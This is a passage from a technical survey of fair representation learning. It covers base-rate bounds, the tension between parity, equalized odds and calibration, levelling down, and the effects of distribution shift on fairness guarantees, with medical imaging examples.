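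| Shortened to 22 numbers, without using gender labels | 82.3% | 58.4% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | At most 52.5% |
| TEMPER, strictest setting | 82.4% | At most 52.5% |
| TEMPER, looser setting | 94.2% | At most 60% |

Shortening the template alone removes most of the information about gender. At the same match rate, TEMPER's strictest setting lowers the best probe's score by about six more points. The looser setting has a clearer advantage, since its match rate is about 12 points higher than the shortened template's at similar leakage.

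The results for ethnicity are less certain. With four groups, chance is 25%, and TEMPER kept the best probe's score at or below 27.5% with a match rate of 79.6%. Those probes were trained on a different photo collection. When Öztürk and colleagues trained new probes on other people from the test collection, the scores were above 27.5% for every TEMPER setting they tried, and for one setting the score rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

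Gender cannot be completely removed from templates that still identify people. An attacker who already has a template of the same person, labelled with their gender, can match the two and read the label. TEMPER can therefore protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled template, and even for them, reducing leakage makes recognition less accurate.

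## What removal costs in accuracy and in other kinds of fairness

Removing A from the code Z can make predictions worse even when everyone who uses Z works with the same population as in training. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that, in this situation, removing sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept always harms performance. The harm depends largely on how much the groups' base rates differ.

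### The base-rate bound

The usual sources for the central result are McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

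where eₐ = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) is the error rate in group a and πₐ is its base rate.

The proof is short. Within a group, wrong approvals push the approval rate above the base rate and wrong refusals push it below. The two rates can therefore differ by at most the group's error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate r, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If the approval rates differ by Δ, the same steps give a limit of |π₀ − π₁| − Δ, so each percentage point of parity gap lowers the limit by one percentage point.

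In the bank example, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. At least one of them must therefore be 15% or more, even if the bank knows exactly who would repay. The table shows what happens if such a bank approves equal numbers from each group, always taking repayers first.

| Approved, of 100 in each group | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 1 |
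|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 | 15% | 15% | 75% | 100% | 21% |
| 60 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 43% |

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can be low even when the error for a minority is large. If group 1 made up a tenth of the applicants, the bank in the last row would have an overall error rate of only 3%.

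The bound applies to every predictor that satisfies parity, including one that uses the raw features, so the loss of accuracy comes from parity itself. But the bound only sets a minimum for the sum of the error rates. The original bank's error rates of 20% and 16% already add up to more than the 30-point minimum, so the bound alone does not show that parity would make its decisions less accurate.

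A fair representation can have another drawback, which McNamara and colleagues call the "cost of mistrust". Cleaning the data restricts what a hostile user can do, but it equally restricts honest users, who could have solved the fair prediction problem better with the original data.

### What happens to equality of opportunity

Let T and F be a group's true and false positive rates. Its approval rate is πT + (1 − π)F. If both groups have the same T and the same F, parity requires

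(π₀ − π₁)(T − F) = 0.

When base rates differ between groups, a predictor that satisfies marginal invariance can also satisfy equalized odds only if it approves repayers and defaulters equally often (T = F). Such a predictor is useless for telling them apart, so no informative predictor can meet both criteria.

Equality of opportunity can survive, because it requires only T to be equal. The last row of the table satisfies both parity and equality of opportunity. The price is a higher false positive rate in the group with the lower base rate:

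F₁ = ((π₀ − π₁)T + (1 − π₀)F₀) / (1 − π₁).

If T is 80% in both groups and F₀ is 20%, the bank would have to approve 46% of group 1's defaulters. Marginal invariance does not require this solution. In the first two rows of the table, the approval rates are equal but the true positive rates differ by 50 and 25 points. So whether equality of opportunity holds can depend on where a later user sets the cut-off.

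Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the argument to approximate fairness. In either group,

|T − F| ≤ (parity gap + larger of the gaps in T and F) / |π₀ − π₁|.

The bank that satisfied equalized odds, with T = 80% and F = 20%, is exactly at this limit. Its parity gap is 18 points, and 18 / 0.3 = 60, the difference between T and F. Matsui Smola and Smola trained adversarial, variational and clustering encoders on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most results were well below the limit, so these methods gave up more fairness than their predictions required. Randomised group-specific cut-offs like those of Hardt and colleagues, which need A at each decision, stayed close to the limit until further accuracy required unequal error rates.

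### Class-conditional invariance and calibration

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, avoid the base-rate bound by training a separate adversary for each label. If the codes for each label have the same distribution in both groups, the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F are also the same in both groups. The parity gap is then |π₀ − π₁| · |T − F|, where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' base rates. This gap never exceeds the difference in base rates, and a perfect predictor is possible again.

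Their method also gives the two labels equal weight in the prediction loss, which helps equalise the groups' overall error rates. On Adult, it almost closed a gap of about 12 points between the sexes' error rates. But it made more errors in total because only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, and the loss gives them as much total weight as the other three quarters. On COMPAS, where the labels are nearly balanced, it lost less accuracy than the other fair representation methods compared.

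The remaining conflict is with calibration. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% have Y = 1, whichever group they belong to. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in group a with code z has the favourable label are

πₐ / (1 − πₐ) × p(z | Y = 1) / p(z | Y = 0).

Under class-conditional invariance, the second factor is the same in both groups. The first is 1.5 in group 0 of the bank example and 0.43 in group 1, so the odds of repayment are 3.5 times as high in group 0 for any code that doesn't reveal the label with certainty. For example, if a code is equally common among repayers and defaulters, applicants with that code have a 60% chance of repaying in group 0 and a 30% chance in group 1. A classifier that uses only Z must give them the same score, so it can't be calibrated in both groups. Marginal invariance also conflicts with calibration,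 because it gives both groups the same average score, while calibrated scores would average 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1.

This conflict was behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were calibrated. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can be calibrated and have equal error rates at every cut-off. As Parikh and colleagues note, a calibrated score can still give equal error rates at one chosen cut-off, so the conflict is less severe for a single yes-or-no decision than for a representation that others will reuse.

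### A comparison on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets: Adult, Dutch census records, the US neighbourhood crime data, Taiwanese credit records and COMPAS. They used each dataset with its natural base rates, with equal base rates, and with half or three-quarters of the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate. They chose Balunović and colleagues' normalizing flows as the encoder because most other methods had failed to remove A. They did 1,800 runs in total on these datasets, using different settings and three random seeds. They did another 60 runs on diagnosing edema (excess fluid, here in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

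The table gives the average results with half of the positive examples removed. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. AUC is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89 / 79 / 86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 90 / 71 / 89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
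| Neighbourhood crime | 85 / 67 / 85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 75 / 68 / 75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 71 / 64 / 69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| Edema | 84 / 83 / 83 | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 85 / 84 / 84 | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

On Adult, marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it lowered AUC by 10 points and widened the equalized-odds gap from 28 points to 40. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUC by only 3 points and narrowed the equalized-odds gap to 8. The conflict is clearest on the Dutch data, where ordinary training was already close to equalized odds and marginal invariance raised the gap from 5 points to 31. The gap was still 27 points with the natural base rates, so the artificial removal of examples does not explain this result. The tables do not report the gap in true positive rates separately,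 so it is unclear how much of the damage affects equality of opportunity.

The probes show how marginal invariance causes the damage. On the Dutch data, enforcing it lowered the best probe's AUC for predicting sex from 77 to 52, close to chance. But among people with the same label, the AUC rose from 77 to 79. The encoder had made the codes for men and women similar overall by giving different codes to men and women with the same label.

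Marginal invariance worsened calibration, as the theory predicts. On the Dutch data, the average prediction error (the actual rate minus the average predicted probability) differed between the sexes by 44 points under marginal invariance, close to the 42-point difference in base rates. The gap in error was 22 points under ordinary training and 23 under class-conditional invariance.

In the X-ray data, the base rates differed by only about 10 points for edema and 8 for cardiomegaly, and both kinds of invariance lowered AUC by about one point. Marginal invariance also narrowed the equalized-odds gap. But these results are for partial removal, since probes could still predict sex from the codes with an AUC above 60, compared with 98 under ordinary training.

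Class-conditional alignment did not always reduce the equalized-odds gap. On the neighbourhood crime data, the gap grew from 20 points to 28, though the test set has only 400 neighbourhoods and the gap varied widely between runs. On the X-rays, marginal alignment at medium strength left gaps of 1.9 points for edema and 1.0 for cardiomegaly, while class-conditional alignment at the same strength left 4.2 and 2.2. Similarly, with gradient reversal, the ordinary adversary left smaller gaps (3.3 and 3.7 points) than the version that took account of the diagnosis (7.4 and 7.8), although probes could still identify sex easily in both cases.

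A likely reason is that ordinary training favours the group with the higher base rate and complete marginal invariance favours the other group, so partial alignment can happen to produce near-equality. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier studies may have found marginal methods beneficial because the methods failed to remove A completely. They conclude that a model should encode only as much demographic information as accurate and fair prediction requires, rather than none.

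The figures for Adult need particular caution. The paper's results for each random seed show equalized-odds gaps of 41, 41 and 48 points for class-conditional invariance, which cannot average to the 8 points in the main table. The codes listed with those results also leaked much more information about sex among people with the same label, so they probably come from a different version of the model. The Adult figures also depend on the cut-off. The main results use the cut-off that maximised T − F on validation data, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap was 6 points for both kinds of invariance, because the marginally invariant model predicted a high income for very few people. The Dutch results hold at both cut-offs, so they are stronger evidence against marginal invariance.

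### Levelling down

A gap can shrink without anyone being better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it levelling down when equality is achieved by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. They describe a hypothetical system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can narrow the gap by lowering the threshold for flagging Black patients, until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which does not help Black patients.

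Levelling down happens because a fairness criterion requires two rates to be equal but does not specify how high they should be. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the predictions a model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

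The penalties in fair GANs and VAEs have the same weakness, because they measure only how much the groups differ. Zhang and colleagues' adversary on Adult and the Fairness GAN on CelebA both narrowed the gap in true positive rates mainly by lowering the higher rate. Readers need the rate for each group, because the gap alone doesn't show such losses.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as an alternative. The bank could require a true positive rate of at least 80% in each group, which would mean approving more good borrowers in group 1 and leaving group 0 unchanged. This would lower accuracy somewhat, because the bank would probably approve more defaulters too. Minimum rates are harder to apply when resources are fixed, because a hospital that can scan only 1,000 people has to scan fewer from one group to scan more from the other. With a class-conditionally invariant code, nobody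 can raise the rate for one group alone, because every classifier on Z has the same true positive rate in both groups.

### Differences within a label

Another objection to class-conditional invariance, from Parikh and colleagues, is that people with the same label may differ in ways that matter. Suppose a disease is severe in half of the sick patients in group 0 and a fifth of those in group 1. Class-conditional invariance requires sick patients to have the same distribution of codes in both groups, so a given code can't correspond to the same severity in each.

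The base-rate bound shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Among sick patients, any "urgent" flag based on Z must go to the same share of both groups. Since the shares of severe cases differ by 30 points, the flag's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 30 points. If 35% of the sick patients in each group receive the flag, at least 15% of those in group 0 have severe disease without a flag, and at least 15% of those in group 1 have mild disease with one. Recording severity and matching patients within each level would avoid the problem, but many datasets contain only a diagnosis.

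### When the base rates are themselves unjust

All of these losses in accuracy and fairness assume that the labels are correct. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) repeat the common argument that parity may be the better measure when past decisions were biased, because it does not depend on them. On this view, the base-rate bound measures only how far a fair model must disagree with biased records.

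Suppose that 60% of each group in the bank example would repay, but the records wrongly list half of group 1's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 60% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. A model that predicts true repayment perfectly approves 60% of each group and so satisfies parity. Measured against the records, it is wrong about 30% of group 1, which is the minimum error under the bound. Class-conditional invariance would do worse, because it would match group 1's wrongly recorded repayers, along with its real defaulters, to the defaulters in group 0.

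The argument is strongest for labels that record someone's judgment, such as a hiring decision or a rating of attractiveness. It is weaker when the label is accurate but the circumstances behind it are unjust. If discrimination has left one group with lower incomes, more of its members may be unable to repay a loan, and giving them one may harm them. Parity might still be a reasonable aim for a policy that shares out opportunities, but the bank would have to accept the extra defaults or offer better terms. Some base rates differ for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men.

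Parity also does not correct the labels. A model trained on the faulty bank records could approve 60% of each group and still choose the wrong people in group 1, because the records label some good borrowers as bad. Nobody can tell from the recorded outcomes and predictions alone whether the labels are wrong, so choosing between the two kinds of invariance requires outside evidence about how the labels were made, such as an audit of past decisions or a follow-up of applicants the bank refused.

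## When a fairness guarantee can survive distribution shift

A representation's invariance holds only for a particular population, but the banks or hospitals that use it may serve different people a year later or in another city. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what has changed.

### Five kinds of change

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the data changes. The table divides its categories a little further and shows what each change does on its own.

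| What changes | Example | Does marginal invariance survive? | Does class-conditional invariance survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | A clinic starts to see more older patients | Yes | Yes |
| Base rates | A new contraceptive pill makes a disease more common among women | Usually not | Yes |
| Inputs | A hospital buys a different type of camera | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| How a condition presents | Doctors begin to diagnose one group later, when the disease is more advanced | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
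| How people assign labels | A second hospital uses different rules for diagnosing one group | Yes | Not necessarily |

A model's parity gap stays the same if the distribution of its inputs within each group doesn't change. Its equalized-odds gap stays the same if the distribution of its inputs among people with the same group and label doesn't change. New labelling rules don't change the inputs, so they can't affect the parity gap, but they can change the equalized-odds gap because they change which people have the same label.

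Both kinds of invariance survive a change in group sizes only if the new members of each group resemble the old ones. Even then, overall accuracy falls if the model is less accurate for the group that has grown.

### A change in one group's base rate

Suppose that Z is a single bit and that the classifier simply predicts Ŷ = Z. In both groups, Z = 1 for 80% of people with Y = 1 and for 20% of people with Y = 0. The base rate is 50% in both groups, so Z is both marginally and class-conditionally invariant. Then the base rate in group 1 falls to 25%. The share of that group with Z = 1 becomes

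0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Receive Ŷ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Have Y = 1, among those with Ŷ = 1 | 80% | 80% | 57% |

Marginal invariance no longer holds, and the classifier has a parity gap of 15 percentage points. The true and false positive rates are still equal across groups, so equality of opportunity and equalized odds both hold. But a positive prediction has become less reliable for group 1.

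This result requires the inputs to stay the same within each class and group:

P_new(X | Y, A) = P_old(X | Y, A).

If the distribution of X given Y and A stays the same, so does the distribution of Z given Y and A, because a fixed encoder calculates Z from X. Parikh and colleagues use this argument to prove that class-conditional invariance survives a change in base rates. Their proof covers every classifier on Z, including one that a user trains later on the new population.

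Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that, under this shift, any fixed classifier keeps the same true and false positive rates for each group, however it was built. Unfairness therefore carries over as well as fairness. A model with true positive rates of 80% and 70% for two groups at the first hospital will have the same 10-point gap at the second.

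They also show how rarely parity survives. Let T and F be a group's true and false positive rates, and let π and π′ be its old and new base rates. If a classifier satisfies parity before the change, it does so afterwards only if

(π₀′ − π₀)(T₀ − F₀) = (π₁′ − π₁)(T₁ − F₁).

In the example, T − F is 0.6 in both groups, so parity survives only if the two base rates change by the same number of percentage points. The only general exception is a classifier with T = F in both groups, which is useless. A remark in the paper gives an easier condition, that both base rates change by the same proportion, but this preserves parity only if the groups also have equal false positive rates.

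Parikh and colleagues tested the prediction by training encoders on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 2 points to 19. With class-conditional invariance, it grew from 1 point to 32, while the equalized-odds gap fell from 5 points to 3. The class-conditional code probably lost more parity because it predicts the label better.

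Asiaee and Aryan found the same pattern in simulated data. The equalized-odds gap stayed near 3 points at every size of shift, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20 points. In both papers, the researchers created the shift by changing how many people of each class and group they included, which kept the distribution of inputs within each class and group the same. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that real shifts meet the condition.

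Parity can be restored after such a shift, but doing so can lower accuracy and widen the equalized-odds gap. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, corrects the model's scores with Bayes' rule, and chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that the approval rates match. On a version of Adult with base rates of 15% and 40%, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On simulated data, the parity gap fell from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 2.9 points to about 15. New cut-offs without the Bayes correction did almost as well, with a parity gap of 2.3 points, because the correction does not change the order of scores within a group. Like other methods that use group-specific cut-offs, this one needs A for every decision.

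### When the condition fails

When a base rate changes, something else usually changes too. Parikh and colleagues mention updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of a base-rate shift, but new criteria can also change what a typical patient with the label looks like. For example, if a model detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both groups, and two-thirds of each group's patients have a severe case, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. If new criteria add mild cases in group 1 until they make up half of its patients, the true positive rate for that group falls to 75%. Equality of opportunity no longer holds, even though the model's prediction for any given patient is the same as before.

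Labelling errors have a different effect. Suppose that in the single-bit example, with a base rate of 50% in both groups, a hospital records a random half of group 1's patients with Y = 1 as having Y = 0. Nobody's features change, so half of each group still receives Ŷ = 1 and parity holds. Measured against the records, group 1's true positive rate is still 80%, because the errors are random. But a third of its recorded negatives are really positives, which doubles its false positive rate from 20% to 40% and makes equalized odds appear to fail.

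Group 1's recorded base rate falls from 50% to 25% in both the first example and this one. A real fall breaks parity but preserves equalized odds, while the labelling errors do the reverse. A hospital that monitors only recorded base rates therefore cannot tell which guarantee it has lost.

### What no representation can guarantee

*Impossibility results for fair representations*, by Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, considers the much stronger requirement that every classifier on Z be fair in every possible population. It proves that only a useless representation can meet this requirement.

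The proof for demographic parity covers any classifier that does not give everyone the same prediction. Such a classifier always approves some kind of person in one group and refuses some kind of person in the other. In a population with only these two kinds of people, the parity gap is 100 percentage points. For the bank, this could be a new branch where every applicant from group 0 has a steady job and no applicant from group 1 does.

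A similar construction shows that equalized odds can fail even if the rule that labels each person never changes. Unless the classifier always agrees with the labels or always contradicts them, there is a population in which the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates add up to at least 100 percentage points.

These results do not contradict the one about base rates, because that result requires the distribution of inputs within each class and group to stay the same, and these constructions change it by replacing the people. The constructions are also worst cases. In *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, a revised version of the work, Lechner and Ben-David (2022) acknowledge that such an extreme set of applicants may be unlikely, though they expect any shift to have some effect on fairness. The proofs do not show how large that effect would be after a moderate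 shift.

One of the paper's examples is misleading. A training set contains 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The paper treats the different ratio as the obstacle to parity. But its own definition of parity compares the groups' approval rates, so the ratio makes no difference. Parity at the branch depends on whether the applicants from each group resemble that group's members in the training set.

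Another theorem concerns two tasks in a single, unchanged population. Suppose a data owner wants one representation for predicting both loan repayment and illness, and the two groups differ in their rates of repayment, illness or both. According to the theorem, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also ensure that every classifier using it satisfies equalized odds for both.

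This is because the perfect predictor of repayment would be one of the classifiers on Z, so it would have to satisfy equalized odds for illness. Ill people would then have to repay equally often in both groups, and so would healthy people. By the same reasoning, the perfect predictor of illness requires repayers to be ill equally often in both groups, and defaulters too. These conditions can all hold only if each combination of repayment and illness is equally common in both groups, which would make the base rates equal. The 2022 version correctly excludes tasks whose labels are exact opposites, such as repaying and defaulting, because a representation can satisfy equalized odds for both.

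The theorem does not cover representations that predict each label imperfectly, which include all real ones.

New features can also undo a guarantee, even if they reveal nothing about A by themselves. Suppose Z is a fair coin flip, and a user obtains another feature W that equals Z for people in group 0 and 1 − Z for people in group 1. W is also a fair coin flip in each group, so neither feature alone reveals anything about A, but together they determine it exactly because they match only in group 0. Lechner and Ben-David prove that under equalized odds, too, two sets of features that are each perfectly fair can be as unfair as possible when combined.

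Lechner and Ben-David regard their results as a negative answer to the questions that Creager and colleagues left open about other criteria and distribution shift. That answer holds for a guarantee that covers all tasks and populations, but a narrower guarantee is still possible, as the base-rate result shows. Lechner and Ben-David recommend that anyone who claims to guarantee fairness specify which tasks and populations the guarantee covers.

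### Finding out what has changed

Schrouff and colleagues developed a way to diagnose the shift between a source population, which supplied the training data, and a target population, where a hospital wants to use the model. They start with a causal graph of variables such as age, diagnosis and image, then add a node for the environment, which records whether a patient comes from the source or the target. An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable differs between the populations even among patients who match on its other causes.

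To decide whether to draw an arrow, they test each variable in turn:

1. Reweight the patients so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in the source and the target.
2. Compare the variable's average in the two reweighted datasets. For images, compare the output of a model trained on the source.
3. Repeat the comparison on random resamples of the data, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

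For example, the target may have more cases of a skin disease simply because its patients are older. Reweighting by age removes this explanation, so any remaining difference points to another cause. In comparisons between random halves of the same dataset, the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate of 5%. It also detected an artificial shift created by changing the number of younger patients with one skin condition.

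Their first application was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted the model as correct if the right condition was among its first three guesses. In the US data, its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. In the Colombian data, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

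The tests found differences in everything tested except the sex ratio. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed between the two countries for patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex. For instance, among women over 65 with one common benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia. So neither of the conditions for preserving a parity or equalized-odds gap held.

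The 12.86-point accuracy gap can grow without any change in how well the model recognises each condition. If older Colombians more often have conditions that are hard to recognise, the model's overall accuracy for them will be lower. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from this.

The second application used records from intensive care units at a Boston hospital to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours of data, whether the stay would exceed three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

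Cardiac patients again differed from those in the general units in several ways. They were older, 65% were men compared with 50% in the general units, and they had different existing illnesses and treatments. After accounting for these differences, the tests found no further change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. The likely common cause is the reason for admission, which the model did not include.

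Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize odds between age groups in the general units. In those units, the equalized-odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized-odds gap from 5 points to 16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A similar adjustment for demographic parity also removed the gap in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units. This experiment adjusted a model's output instead of its representation, but the same problem would affect an encoder that is fair only in the general units.

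One known remedy is to use only features that satisfy the conditions for keeping the gap unchanged. No observed feature in the intensive-care graph satisfies them, so the model would have no input features.

The diagnosis depends on a causal graph that the researchers drew from medical knowledge, and an error in the graph could produce misleading arrows. The test compares only averages and may miss real changes when there are few patients. A hospital can use it to find problems, but a result of "no significant difference" does not show that a variable is safe to rely on. The method also needs some labelled data from the target, which a hospital may not have when it first adopts a model.

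### Whether removing A prepares a model for a shift

Charles Jones and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, look at accuracy within each group instead of the gaps between groups. Their main theorem is that removing A cannot achieve two aims at once if the training and test data come from the same population:

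- It is effective if it removes information about A that ordinary training would have kept.
- It is harmless if the representation still contains everything in X that helps to predict Y.

They divide the features X into two parts. X_C contains the features that the condition causes, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, and X_A contains the features that group membership causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. The proof has four steps:

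1. A fair representation can use only X_C, because X_A reveals the group.
2. Ordinary training keeps whatever helps to predict Y and ignores the rest. If it keeps information about A, then X_A must help to predict Y in the training data, even when X_C is known.
3. The total information about Y is I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_C) + I(Y; X_A | X_C). A representation that uses only X_C can contain at most the first term, so it is harmless only if the second term is zero. In other words, X_A must not help to predict Y in the test data once X_C is known.
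4. If the two datasets come from the same population, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

Step 1 is not always true, because a model can use information about A to cancel a group difference in another feature, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. But a more direct argument leads to the same conclusion. If Z keeps everything useful for predicting Y, then P(Y = 1 | Z) = P(Y = 1 | X) for everyone, so the best possible prediction depends only on Z. If Z is also independent of A, so is that prediction. A model that keeps only what it needs for the best prediction would therefore have no information about A to remove.

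Both arguments assume ideal training. With too little data, an ordinary model may pick up irrelevant information about A, and removing that information could help even without a shift. Jones and colleagues doubt that this is common in large models trained on large datasets. Their theorem does not show how much accuracy a model loses, whereas Zhao and Gordon's bound does when base rates differ.

Under the theorem, removal can succeed only if A helps to predict Y in the training data and this link disappears in the population where people use the model. The team describes three mechanisms that could create such a link and imitates each one by altering the data for group 1.

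| Mechanism | Example | How the team imitated it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: the condition looks different in each group | Doctors diagnose one group later | Made the images less sharp for half of group 1's patients with the disease |
| Prevalence: the condition is more common in one group | A dataset contains more men than women with the disease | Deleted half of group 1's patients with the disease |
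| Annotation: people label the groups differently | Hospitals with different patients follow different diagnostic practices | Labelled half of group 1's patients with the disease as healthy |

The experiments used two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. The attribute A was sex, age, race or skin type, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. For each combination, the team trained three methods (ordinary training, an adversary and a class-conditional adversary) on the unaltered data and on each of the three altered versions. They repeated each training setup five times, for a total of 660 runs. Group 1 was women, non-white patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. All the tests used unaltered images.

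When the training data were unaltered too, the adversary never clearly improved accuracy for either group, as the theorem predicts. After training on altered data, it helped noticeably under only one of the three mechanisms, presentation disparities, and only when A was easy to predict from the images. In those cases, group 1's accuracy rose by a few percentage points at most, while group 0's stayed about the same. When A was hard to predict, the adversary lowered accuracy for both groups under every mechanism, sometimes by well over 10 points. The class-conditional adversary behaved broadly the same way.

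The result for presentation shift may have differed because of how the shift was simulated. Only patients in group 1 with the disease had blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. An ordinary model could learn to rely on blur and then miss the disease in sharp images. An adversary discourages the encoder from recording blur because blur reveals the group. Deleting or relabelling patients does not alter the images in this way.

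The prevalence experiment is also an example of the base-rate result. Deleting patients at random does not change what the remaining ones look like, so a model's true positive rate within each group is the same with or without the deleted patients in the test data. The team measured accuracy, not true positive rates, so the experiments do not show whether equality of opportunity improved.

Across the 11 combinations, the adversary did better relative to ordinary training when A was easier to predict. The rank correlation was 0.60 for group 0 and 0.56 for group 1, both statistically significant. However, A was easier to predict in all six X-ray combinations than in any of the five skin and retinal ones. The X-ray collections are also much larger, so the correlation may partly reflect the type of image or the amount of data.

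The weight on the adversary is another possible explanation, because the team used the same weight for every dataset. Elhabebe and colleagues' results were very sensitive to this weight, and a weight that suits X-rays may be too high for a small retinal dataset. The team made sure that the adversary predicted A no better than always guessing the larger group would, but it did not report testing the finished representations with new probes, so some information about A may have remained.

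All of these biases were artificial, and real ones are likely to be more complicated. A late diagnosis changes an X-ray in more ways than blurring does, and Schrouff and colleagues found several changes at once in both of their applications. The unaltered datasets served as the unbiased test data, but they probably contain biases of their own. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see no easy solution, because anyone with a truly unbiased dataset could train on it and would not need to remove A. Multi-hospital studies of chest X-rays test models on real shifts, but any of the hospitals may have biased records.

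## Tests on new hospitals, regions and image collections

Two large studies have tested adversarial encoders on medical images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. One found that removing information about A made models fairer on average in the new hospitals, but the other found no significant benefit.

### Chest X-rays from Boston and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. They trained one model for each combination of four tasks, four choices of A, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. Three tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The fourth was to recognise images with no abnormality, labelled "No Finding". A was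 age, race, sex, or race and sex combined.

Two of the six methods, DANN and CDANN, were adversarial. In DANN, the adversary receives only the representation Z, while CDANN also takes the diagnosis into account. The other four were ordinary training, two methods that give more weight to small or badly served groups, and one that averages the model's weights over training.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the share of ill patients whom a model misses. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "No Finding", where a false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. If Y = 1 means illness, equal rates across groups satisfy equality of opportunity. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 or over, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

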